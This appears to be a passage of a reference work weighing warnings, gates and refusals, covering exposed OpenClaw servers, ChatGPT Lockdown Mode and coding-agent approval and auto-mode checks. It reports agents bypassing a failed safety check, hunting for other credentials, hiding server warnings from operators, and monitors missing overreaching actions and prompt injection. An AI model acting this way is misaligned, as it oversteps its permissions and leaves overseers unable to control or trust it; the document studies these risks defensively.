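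Meanwhile, the project was making it easier to run the assistant on rented servers. The release that required authentication also added guides for five cloud hosting services, including one for a "one-click" installation. OpenClaw's *docs*, a change to its security policy, tells operators not to expose the web interface to the public internet because it is "not hardened for public exposure". It recommends keeping the gateway on loopback and connecting through an encrypted tunnel. These instructions are compatible with the hosting guides, but an operator has to read both.

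### An audit that operators must run

The command "openclaw security audit" inspects an OpenClaw installation and lists what it finds by severity. It checks who can send the assistant messages, what the assistant can do in response, and whether the gateway is open to the network with weak or no authentication. The "--fix" option also repairs some of the problems. The setup prompt includes a recommendation to run the audit regularly.

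The audit blocks nothing, and people see its findings only if they run the command, so it mostly reaches those already concerned about security. It helps them much more than a log line would, because it lists the problems in one place, includes fixes and appears when they are ready to act.

OpenClaw's *Security* presents the audit as a way to find out whether an installation has drifted from the project's "conservative defaults". Yet the audit also warns about a default setting that gives the assistant broad freedom to run commands. According to OpenClaw's description of the audit, this warning is "not proof of a bug", because the project chose the setting for trusted personal assistants. An operator who changes nothing and still gets a warning could reasonably conclude that other findings are optional too.

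The developers gave many hazardous settings names that begin with "dangerously", which puts a warning in the configuration file where later editors will see it. The audit reports each known dangerous switch that is on. Operators can suppress individual findings, but the audit then always reports that suppressions are active, so a new administrator can tell that somebody silenced a warning.

The October manual lists one of these dangerous settings as having no effect. In version 2026.1.21, the control page began rejecting browsers that connected without encryption and could not identify themselves with a key. Operators who needed such connections could set an exception, and version 2026.1.29 added a broader one with "dangerously" in its name and a warning in the audit. The developers later enabled the control page to create a key itself, even on unencrypted connections, which made the dangerous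 setting unnecessary.

This solved the operators' problem of reaching their assistant from another machine, which repeated warnings could not have done. Operators no longer have to turn off the identity check to use unencrypted connections, though those connections still have risks, as the manual points out.

### What the counts of exposed copies show

Scanners soon reported large numbers of reachable copies, but they counted different things.

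| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with one of the two earlier names in the title |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Copies observed at any time in the period |
| Infosecurity Magazine, reporting SecurityScorecard's count | early February | 40,214 | Copies at 28,663 internet addresses |

The highest figure is nearly twice the lowest, but differences in method may explain much of the gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives an average of 1.4 copies per address, so counting addresses instead of copies would bring its figure much closer to Censys's. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz reports 30,000 copies observed for the security company Bitsight over 13 days, and a machine whose address changed in that time may have been counted twice.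 The number of users was also growing quickly, and Censys searched only for the software's old names.

These totals don't show how many assistants strangers could control. Censys found that most of the copies it could reach still required a token, although it gave no exact share. The MongoDB counts also required distinguishing systems that strangers could reach from those they could control.

OpenClaw's design probably explains the tokens. The setup program created one by default, and the gate required one from anybody who opened the gateway to the network. The titles in the search suggest that many of these copies ran versions from before the 29 January release, so the stricter rule in that release can't explain many of the tokens. But without a similar program that lacked the gate to compare it with, nobody can tell how many operators would have set a token anyway.

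An exposed copy is not safe just because it requires a token. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, points out that attackers can try to guess the token or look for other weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the copies in SecurityScorecard's count were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flags 35.4% in a passage about flaws that let attackers run code. Operators fix such flaws by updating the software, so a warning about passwords or network addresses would not have removed them, though it could have kept attackers from reaching the vulnerable program.

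The number of exposed copies may overstate how many operators read a warning and ignored it. Some surely did, but others may have installed the program with a script that skipped the prompt, or may have set a token as the gate instructed and concluded that the gateway was now safe to open.

Other operators may have believed that a firewall protected them. The October manual explains that Docker, the most common container software, routes traffic to containers in a way the machine's usual firewall rules may not cover. An operator could block the port, see the rule in place and still be exposed. The manual recommends scanning the machine's public address to see which ports are open.

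As with Redis, a scan misses the people who heeded a warning. Suppose 100,000 people install an assistant and 20,000 copies end up exposed. All 100,000 people may have seen a warning and one in five ignored it. Or only half may have seen the warning and all of them obeyed it, while 40% of the other half exposed their copies. A scan would find 20,000 exposed copies in both cases, but in the first the maker needs a more persuasive message or a gate, and in the second it needs to show the existing message to more people.

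Better data would separate these cases. The project could compare installations from before and after the prompt appeared in mid-January, if it knew how many of each there were. A scanner could record the version of each copy it found and whether that copy required a token. This would show whether the change on 29 January reduced the share of copies that didn't require one.

### Risk labels and Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

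In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a warning and a stricter mode for some of its products. Its main concern was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system that reads it will follow them. A system with access to private data and the internet could then send the data to a stranger.

OpenAI attached an "Elevated Risk" label to certain functions in ChatGPT, its web browser Atlas and its coding tool Codex. The label is a warning and does not block the function. For example, a developer deciding whether to give Codex internet access sees the label next to the setting, with an explanation of the risks. OpenAI planned to remove a label once it had dealt with the risk well enough, which could keep labels from becoming so numerous that people stop reading them.

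Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting for people who are especially likely to be targets, such as executives and security staff. It limits or disables functions that could leak data. For instance, web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT can't send a request to a live site that an attacker controls. Company administrators can turn it on for selected people.

The mode blocks risky functions for those people, while everyone else sees at most a label. This avoids blocking functions that most customers use safely, but it depends on administrators recognising who is at risk. Elasticsearch's option to enforce its startup checks has the same weakness.

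To test the labels fairly, researchers would show them to randomly chosen users and compare how many people turned the function on with and without the labels. They would also have to record what users did next, because someone might reasonably turn on internet access and then keep confidential files out of that project.

### AI tests with faulty isolation

AI developers are also operators when they test their models. Some tests measure whether a model can break into computer systems, and these are meant to run in an environment that can't reach real systems. In 2026, Anthropic and other developers disclosed tests in which this isolation was faulty. Such a mistake can endanger outsiders who don't know about the test and can't see any warning about it.

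A warning in a log would be a poor safeguard here, because a test may run unattended for hours and an AI agent can act long before anyone reads it. A check that can block the test would be better. Before each run, a program inside the environment could try to contact an outside machine that the testers control, and the test would start only if every attempt failed. This checks the actual connection rather than the settings. OpenClaw's manual recommends scanning one's own address for the same reason.

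The check would have to run from the same place as the model and with the same permissions, or it might miss a route that only the model can use. It would also have to keep running throughout the test, since someone could change the network after the test starts. Some tests need limited outside access, for example to download software. For those tests, the testers would have to list the permitted destinations and confirm that all others stay blocked.

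## Approval prompts and bypass settings in coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands in a shell, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. A programmer who runs one on his own computer is also an operator, and has to decide what it may access and do. One wrong command can delete a month's work or publish a password. His most important setting is how much the agent can do without asking him.

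### Prompts, bypasses and automated checks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command by default. The prompt is a confirmation, since it displays the command and waits for the user to approve or reject it. A user can also click "don't ask again" or write an allow rule to approve a whole class of commands in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex also offer both single approvals and broader ones that last for a session or longer.

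A bypass setting removes all the prompts. When a user starts Claude Code with the option "--dangerously-skip-permissions", the agent runs its commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, advises against using this option outside isolated environments. The word "dangerously" puts a warning in the option's name, as in OpenClaw's riskiest settings, but nothing stops or delays a user who types it.

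Other makers gave this option different names. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, turned off the prompts in four agents for an experiment. The option for Codex also contains "dangerously", and it turns off both the prompts and the sandbox that restricts which files and network connections the agent can reach. Google's Gemini CLI uses "--yolo", and OpenCode uses "--auto", which sounds like a convenience. Even a frightening name can warn only people who read it, and a user who saves the option in a script may never look at it again.

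Someone who downloads a project could also get its settings without noticing. To guard against this, Claude Code starts the session with approval prompts on even if the project's own settings file specifies bypass mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In March 2026 Anthropic added a third option, auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the review works. Actions that only read files go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Shell commands and most other actions go to the reviewing model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. A fast first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass blocks or allows them.

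When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It may also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If the agent is running from a script, with nobody to ask, the program stops. The user can therefore overrule a block, except for a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the check is meant never to approve. For those, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command himself.

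### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with usage data. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks.

Many people may well approve prompts without reading them, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but that rate is not enough to establish it. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who never read anything. Users reject 3% of prompts, far more than the share of dangerous commands in this example, presumably because they often want the work done differently.

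The rejected plans show that users read some of what the agent presents. But users can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, and they have little reason to object to a command that runs the project's tests. The difference in how they respond to plans and commands is therefore weak evidence about how carefully they read commands.

The settings people choose are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run anything, which is nearly the same in practice. Anthropic recommends using bypass mode only in isolated environments, and some of the bypass sessions probably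 did run in them, so at most a quarter of interactive sessions went against that advice.

*Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that 15.4% of 2,660 agent setups either approved a broad class of commands in advance or used an outside package without pinning its version. The share with broad approvals is therefore at most 15.4%. Anthropic's much higher share may reflect what people do on their own machines, where approval rules build up as they click through prompts.

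The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not show what the command would do, such as a request to run a setup script whose contents were not displayed. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

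### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

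The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and allowed 110.

The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those, about one in 20. They were no better at catching its mistakes than at catching dangerous commands generally, so a second look by a person would have added little.

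The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with the habituation experiments, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the planted command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a stricter policy can be less safe when reviewers get tired. A reviewer may read every request when there are five, but approve the dangerous one without looking when there are 300. One remedy is to ask less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts when Claude Code ran commands in a sandbox without asking.

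But tiredness explains only part of the result, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may have been approving them without reading from the beginning. Showing fewer prompts would not help someone who can't tell what a command does.

With 1,053 testers, chance is not much of a concern, and the rough margin of error for the share they stopped is 11.5% to 16%. Real users may behave differently, however. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. In an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings, nearly half the participants gave that sort of reason for clicking through. Anthropic calls its participants professional testers, but that description does not establish how many were experienced programmers.

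Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to argue for a change it had already decided to make. The comparison may also favour the check because someone had swapped the dangerous command into a session where it did not belong, and the check works by comparing commands with what the user asked for. Real mistakes by agents usually have some connection to the task, so they may be harder to catch. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the announcement does not report how many harmless commands this one blocked in the study.

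Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. If real users refused commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still have approved more than half of the dangerous ones. Bypass mode would have run all 1,053 commands in the study, so the prompts prevented about one in seven.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Those who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

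Several differences could explain why they stopped so many more. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas a programmer usually sees a raw command. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to look out for them. The session lasted about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue. Which actions were unwanted also depended mostly on personal taste. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

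In a second group, an automated reviewer let eight of the required actions through and asked people about the other ten actions, including all seven unwanted ones. Getting fewer prompts did not appear to make people more careful. They stopped 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly fewer than the group asked to approve every action, though the difference could be due to chance.

Yan asked a third group to set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of the 140 rules. They stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions, mostly because they approved the prompts that their own rules produced. Part of this group joined after the main random assignment, so comparisons with the other groups are less reliable.

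### How often the automated check is wrong

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' ordinary work. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true miss rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

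If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would, at these rates, catch about eight of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so one block in six would be justified. A false alarm usually makes the agent try another way without involving the user, so this ratio is less of a problem here than it would be for a check that stopped a whole system.

These rates may no longer apply, because Anthropic strengthened the check before making auto mode the default. The changes followed tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and lowered the share of simulated attacks that the check missed from 12% to 7%. A stricter check may also block more harmless actions, but the August announcement gives no new false-alarm rate.

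It does include data from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work. A model also judged how harmful the actions were. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common serious harm is in either mode.

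Independent results are less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about what the agent could change. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which are never sent to the reviewing model. Among the actions it did review, the model missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose hard cases on purpose. But users often give vague instructions, and the check depends on those instructions.

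Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step, but the agent also finished fewer tasks safely with auto mode (44.0% compared with 57.4%). The two versions ran in different programs, so auto mode's check may not account for all of these differences. Both the agent and the reviewing model came from companies other than Anthropic, so the study did not test the product that customers use.

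A second set of tasks shows a limit of any reviewer, human or automated, that sees only the command. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files when run in one folder and source code when run in another, depending on a file it refers to. Under auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of otherwise identical harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues built an alternative that runs the command in a sealed copy of the project and then judges what changed. It reduced the harm rate to 6.9% and blocked 2.0% of the harmless tasks when it replaced the built-in check in Claude Code. They designed both the alternative and this set of tasks, so their result also needs an outside test.

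| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, agents' real mistakes and ordinary work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, commands planted in the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, vague tasks, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, effects hidden from the reviewer | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm | 3.9% of tasks |

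The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger, and the 89% from the tester study applies only to an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode improves on bypassing every prompt but is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully. In August it still recommended manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

Data on other companies' agents are scarce, and approval and bypass rates for Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot do not seem to be public. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, which has its own automated reviewer. Each model faced 720 attempts to make it follow planted instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when the reviewer was on. With Claude models, an average of 0.09% succeeded in bypass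 mode and none in auto mode. The reviewer clearly helped in Codex, but the Claude models resisted so many attempts in bypass mode that the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### Agents as readers of warnings

When an agent installs a server, it may be the only reader of the server's startup warnings. If the agent does not act on a warning or pass it on, the person who asked for the server never hears of it.

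Agents sometimes override the checks they run into. In one incident Anthropic describes, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent that could not log in began searching the machine for other credentials. These cases come from a log of misbehaviour, so they don't show how often agents do this.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how agents respond to messages from a server. Five models had a harmless task, which was to log in and check the free disk space. At login, the server displayed a notice to AI agents, and the strength of the notice varied from trial to trial.

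When the notice was an instruction to withdraw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all 20 trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. The fifth model, Llama 3.3, usually failed to connect properly. When the notice was only a warning, every agent that saw it carried on, as the notice permitted. But agents were also supposed to acknowledge the warning, and none mentioned it to the operator in any of the 100 trials.

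This silence is the most worrying result for operators who rely on an agent. A warning about a missing password would not help them if the agent finished the installation and reported only that the server was running. However, the notices in the experiment were about whether agents should be on the server, not about an unsafe setting, and checking the disk could do no harm. The models were also well behind the best available by late 2026. A newer agent might report a warning that bears directly on its task.

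Munirathinam also tested messages that told an agent to stop partway through a job. Across six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials. In another 120 trials, a program around the agent ended the run when the message appeared. This worked every time, as it would unless the program had a fault.

Agents respond more to a message that comes with a block. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes tests in which a program held back an agent's action if it broke a rule, for example by taking steps in the wrong order, and explained why. The agent could insist by repeating the action, which it did in about 4% of cases for one type of rule and in roughly 1% or fewer for two others. These rates can't be compared directly with those of a human user who approves 97% of prompts, because most of those prompts concern harmless commands, while these agents had broken a rule every time. An agent that dropped an action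 may also have reached the same result another way.

Dhuri's experiment compared written rules with a gate that blocked forbidden requests. Three agents worked on small programs that gave them chances to do something forbidden, such as using an old connection marked "do not use". In 90 steps with the gate on, they made five forbidden requests, three without the written rules and two with them, and the gate blocked all five. All five came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. These numbers are too small to show whether the rules made a difference. The rules also unexpectedly lowered Codex's pass rate on hidden quality tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because it followed one of them very literally.

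Auto mode relies partly on warnings to agents. If a web page or file appears to contain planted instructions, Claude Code adds a warning before the agent reads it. Anthropic tested this warning together with the other protections, so its results do not isolate the warning's effect.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether an agent setting up a server fixes the unsafe settings that the server warns about. Researchers could easily run a randomised comparison of no message, a warning and a refusal with agents, because they can repeat the same installation hundreds of times. They would also need to check whether the agent told the user about the warning.

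## Choosing between a warning, a gate and a refusal

A program that responds weakly to an unsafe setting lets some dangerous systems run, but one that responds strongly stops some harmless ones. Its maker has to judge which error is worse, based on how often the setting leads to harm, how bad the harm is, and how much an operator loses when a harmless system doesn't run.

### A cost comparison

The comparison below is this reference's own arithmetic and not a published result. It uses five quantities:

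- q is the share of flagged configurations that would cause harm if they ran
- L is the loss from one harmful run
- B is the value of one harmless run
- h is the share of harmful runs that a design stops
- f is the share of harmless runs that it stops.

The expected cost per flagged configuration is the loss from harmful runs that get through plus the value of harmless runs that do not:

q(1 − h)L + (1 − q)fB.

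Suppose a refusal has the rates h₁ and f₁, and a weaker design has the rates h₀ and f₀. If the refusal stops more of the harmful runs, it has the lower expected cost when

L/B > (1 − q)/q × (f₁ − f₀)/(h₁ − h₀).

The first factor is the number of harmless configurations per harmful one. The second is the extra share of harmless runs the refusal stops, divided by the extra share of harmful runs it stops.

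If q is 2%, there are 49 harmless configurations for each harmful one. Suppose a confirmation has h = 13.6% and f = 3%, and a precise refusal has h = 89% and f = 5%. The refusal is then the better choice if L exceeds about 1.3B (49 × 0.02/0.754). A blanket refusal stops every flagged configuration, so h and f are both 100%, and it is better than the confirmation only if L exceeds about 55B (49 × 0.97/0.864).

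However, it is easy to do better than this confirmation, which stops so few harmful runs that, at these rates, it is worse than letting everything run unless L exceeds about 11B. The precise refusal is better than letting everything run once L exceeds about 2.8B.

The table applies the same rates to 1,000 flagged configurations, 20 of them harmful, with B set at $100.

| Design | Harmful runs let through | Harmless runs stopped | Total cost if L is $1,000 | Total cost if L is $50,000 |
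|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything runs | 20 | 0 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Confirmation | 17.3 | 29.4 | $20,220 | $866,940 |
| Precise refusal | 2.2 | 49 | $7,100 | $114,900 |
| Blanket refusal | 0 | 980 | $98,000 | $98,000 |

The blanket refusal becomes the cheapest of the four only when L exceeds about 423B, or $42,300 in this example.

A warning stops nothing, so its f is zero, and its h is the share of dangerous configurations that operators fix because of it. When L is $1,000 and operators fix 20%, the total cost is $16,000, less than with the confirmation but more than with the precise refusal. If they fix 73%, as the programmers did in the experiment by Gorski and colleagues, the total cost is $5,400, less than with either alternative. That rate is probably near the upper limit for a server warning, but the example shows that a very good warning can be the best choice when the possible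 loss is moderate.

One program can use several designs, because L varies from one action to the next. Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file is 0 and deleting rows from a live database is 7. A stop is hardly worth the interruption at the bottom of the scale, but near the top a single run can do harm that far outweighs any possible benefit. In one Anthropic session, the agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 pods and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

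### How far to trust the inputs

The 13.6% and 89% are direct measurements from Anthropic's tester study, in which people and an automated check faced the same planted commands. The 3% is also a real figure, but it is only a stand-in for f, because it is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, including any for harmful commands. A user who rejects a harmless command may get the same result another way, and so not lose all of B.

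The 2% and the 5% are assumptions. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the study, and nobody has measured how many flagged commands or server settings would cause harm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of recent sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, but that is a share of sessions rather than actions and doesn't separate justified blocks from false alarms.

A small change in f can change which option is better. In March 2026 Anthropic put the acceptance rate for prompts at 93%, which would make f for the confirmation 7% instead of 3%. The precise refusal would then stop more harmful runs and fewer harmless ones than the confirmation, so it would be the better choice however small the loss.

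A less accurate check weakens the case for a refusal. On the deliberately vague tasks that Ji and colleagues set, the automated check stopped 29.7% of the excessive actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so it was no more likely to stop an excessive action than an acceptable one. At those rates, the refusal beats the confirmation only when L exceeds about 88B. This assumes that people would still stop 13.6% of the harmful actions, which nobody has tested on those tasks.

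The result depends just as heavily on q. If one flagged configuration in 1,000 were harmful, the precise refusal would beat the confirmation only if the loss exceeded about 26B, and the blanket refusal only if it exceeded about 1,120B. If one in five were harmful, those thresholds would fall to about 0.1B and 4.5B. A maker can raise q by improving the check, for example by flagging a database without a password only if it accepts connections from the internet. Attackers wiped all of Flare's bait servers within days, so q for such databases could be very high. If q were 90%, even a blanket refusal would beat the confirmation when the loss was an eighth of the value of a harmless run.

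The formula leaves out the time people spend answering confirmations. If each answer costs $1, then 1,000 confirmations add $1,000 to the total. Anthropic writes that prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those customers chose auto mode, so they may have been more productive anyway.

### What a gate changes

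The formula counts every stopped harmless run as lost. With a gate, the operator can meet the condition and then run the system, so the only loss, c, is what it takes to meet the condition.

Suppose that setting a password takes $5 worth of work and removes the danger. A gate that demands a password then costs $5,000 for 1,000 flagged configurations, whether L is $1,000 or $50,000. That is less than the precise refusal in either column of the table, even though the gate stops all 1,000 operators at first. It is better than letting everything run if

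q × L > c,

which at a q of 2% means a loss of more than $250.

This depends on c being small. On a live database, a new password may mean updating a dozen applications. If that took $100 worth of work, the gate would cost $100,000, slightly more than the blanket refusal. A maker can avoid much of this cost by applying the gate to new installations, where no applications depend on the database yet, and giving existing ones a warning and a deadline. For the same reason, CouchDB's requirement for an administrator account takes little work to meet on a first start.

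A gate also does harm when people fail to meet a condition they could have met. In the warfarin trial, a forgotten phone call probably delayed some patients' treatment. A harmless run was also unusually valuable in that trial because the patient needed the drug. If B is close to L, even a fairly accurate refusal can do more harm than good.

### Workarounds

A workaround reduces both h and f, because operators use it to run some dangerous systems and some harmless ones. If half of the people stopped by the blanket refusal got around it for that one run, both rates would fall to 50%, and the loss needed for the refusal to beat the confirmation would rise only from about 55B to 63B.

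Turning the check off altogether costs more. The precise refusal in the table stops about 67 of the 1,000 configurations, and the blanket refusal stops all of them. If one in ten of the people stopped turns the check off and later suffers a $1,000 loss that the check would have prevented, this adds about $6,700 to the cost of the precise refusal and $100,000 to the cost of the blanket one.

The number of interruptions may matter more than how strict they are. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the permission checks. This is a customer's account in a product announcement, but it fits the finding that a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In the example, a confirmation is milder than a refusal but interrupts all 1,000 operators, while the precise refusal lets 933 of them continue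 uninterrupted.

A maker can also close a workaround without removing the override. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends users' broadest allow rules, such as those that approve anything run through Python. The rules apply again in other modes, so users can still avoid the check, but they have to do it openly by switching modes.

### Losses borne by others

The right value of L depends on whose losses it includes. Suppose a hijacked server costs its operator $100, the same as B, but costs other people $5,000. For 1,000 flagged servers at the earlier rates, letting everything run costs the operators $2,000, and the precise refusal costs them $5,120. If they count only their own losses, they would be right to prefer a warning. Counting everyone's losses, letting everything run costs $102,000 and the refusal costs $16,120.

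Herley's point about externalities also applies to the maker's choice of design. A maker who gives operators what they ask for may choose a design that is too weak, because the strangers whose websites the operators' servers attack are not its customers. The same reasoning appears in the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, a European law on product security. The text published by the Council of the European Union describes poor security and poorly informed users as problems that add costs "for users and society".

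Refusals can harm outsiders too. If a clinic's booking system won't start after an update, its patients lose appointments although they had no say in the settings. B should include their losses, just as L should include the losses of an attack's victims.

### The case for leaving the decision to the operator

People who favour warnings argue that the program can read a setting but not the circumstances. It may detect that a database has no password and accepts outside connections, but not that the machine sits on a closed network behind a firewall. The operator knows this and how much depends on the system, and he will have to explain any outage to his employer. Tesla made a similar argument when it said that drivers should decide where to use Autopilot.

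Research and teaching also need settings that would be reckless elsewhere. Flare could count attacks on open MongoDB servers only because it could run some itself without a password. MongoDB's instructors wanted to hide warnings that made no sense in a classroom. If MongoDB refused to run with such settings, researchers and instructors would have to modify it or use another program.

Other operators would also look for another version, which might be less safe, like the machine images sold without Redis's protected mode. Someone who stays on an old release to avoid a new refusal also misses every security fix in the newer release. With a warning, they at least stay on the current version, where a later message may persuade them. There seem to be no figures on how many operators react to refusals this way.

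Experience with coding agents offers some support for trusting operators. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use these agents, cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than others did. They may have stopped checking each command and started watching the work as a whole, which could be a better use of their attention. But automatic approval also gives users more occasions to interrupt, because they can no longer reject a command before it runs. According to the same study, little is known about whether developers who understand security risks approve actions more carefully.

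Strict protection also takes work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. An operator with an unusual system may spend more time on exceptions than the protection is worth.

### The case for refusing

Those who favour refusal reply that this describes a well-informed operator, and that less informed operators are more likely to leave a database open. People who didn't know they had Redis, or who started an image that somebody else had configured, can't apply their knowledge of the circumstances to a choice they don't know exists, but a refusal would at least make them aware of it.

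On a first start, it also comes when the safe setting is easiest to adopt and before attackers have found the server. Makers can learn more easily than most operators how quickly attackers find such systems. If the maker studies the question once, thousands of small firms don't have to.

The arguments about classrooms and research support an override more than a warning. A researcher who wants an open database can set a clearly named option once, and the program stops anyone who would have opened it by accident. This serves both groups better than a warning, which the researcher doesn't need and the other operator doesn't see. But people copy options into scripts and images, so the next operator inherits a decision he never made. A program could ask for the option again when it detects a new machine, although this would irritate people who install many machines automatically.

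A stronger objection to refusal is that the maker's mistakes affect everyone at once. If a check wrongly flags one in 20 harmless configurations, a warning wastes a little of their operators' attention, but a refusal delivered in an update could stop all of those systems on the same morning. This is a good reason to run a new check as a warning first and count its false alarms, as Kubernetes administrators can.

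Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the check is accurate and whether the operator has a safe way to get what he wants. If both are true, few people lose anything important when the check stops them. If the unsafe setting is the only way to do something useful, as it was for the man who watched his security camera over an open connection, the maker should first look for another way to provide it.

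### The engineering rule and US guidance

Engineers who design machines already rank these measures. Under the 2010 edition of ISO 12100, a voluntary international standard on machinery safety, designers first remove the hazard or reduce it through the design itself. They then add guards and other protective devices against what remains. Warnings and instructions come last and may not replace the first two steps.

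For a power saw, the first step might be a shape that keeps fingers away from the blade, the second a cover that stops the motor when opened, and the third a warning label. In server software, a secure default belongs to the first step, a gate or refusal to the second, and a warning to the third. A confirmation is harder to place because it interrupts like a guard, but it is closer to the third step because it protects only people who read it.

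Safer design comes first in the order because it works even if nobody pays attention. But not every hazard calls for a refusal, since operators will soon remove a guard that makes the machine useless.

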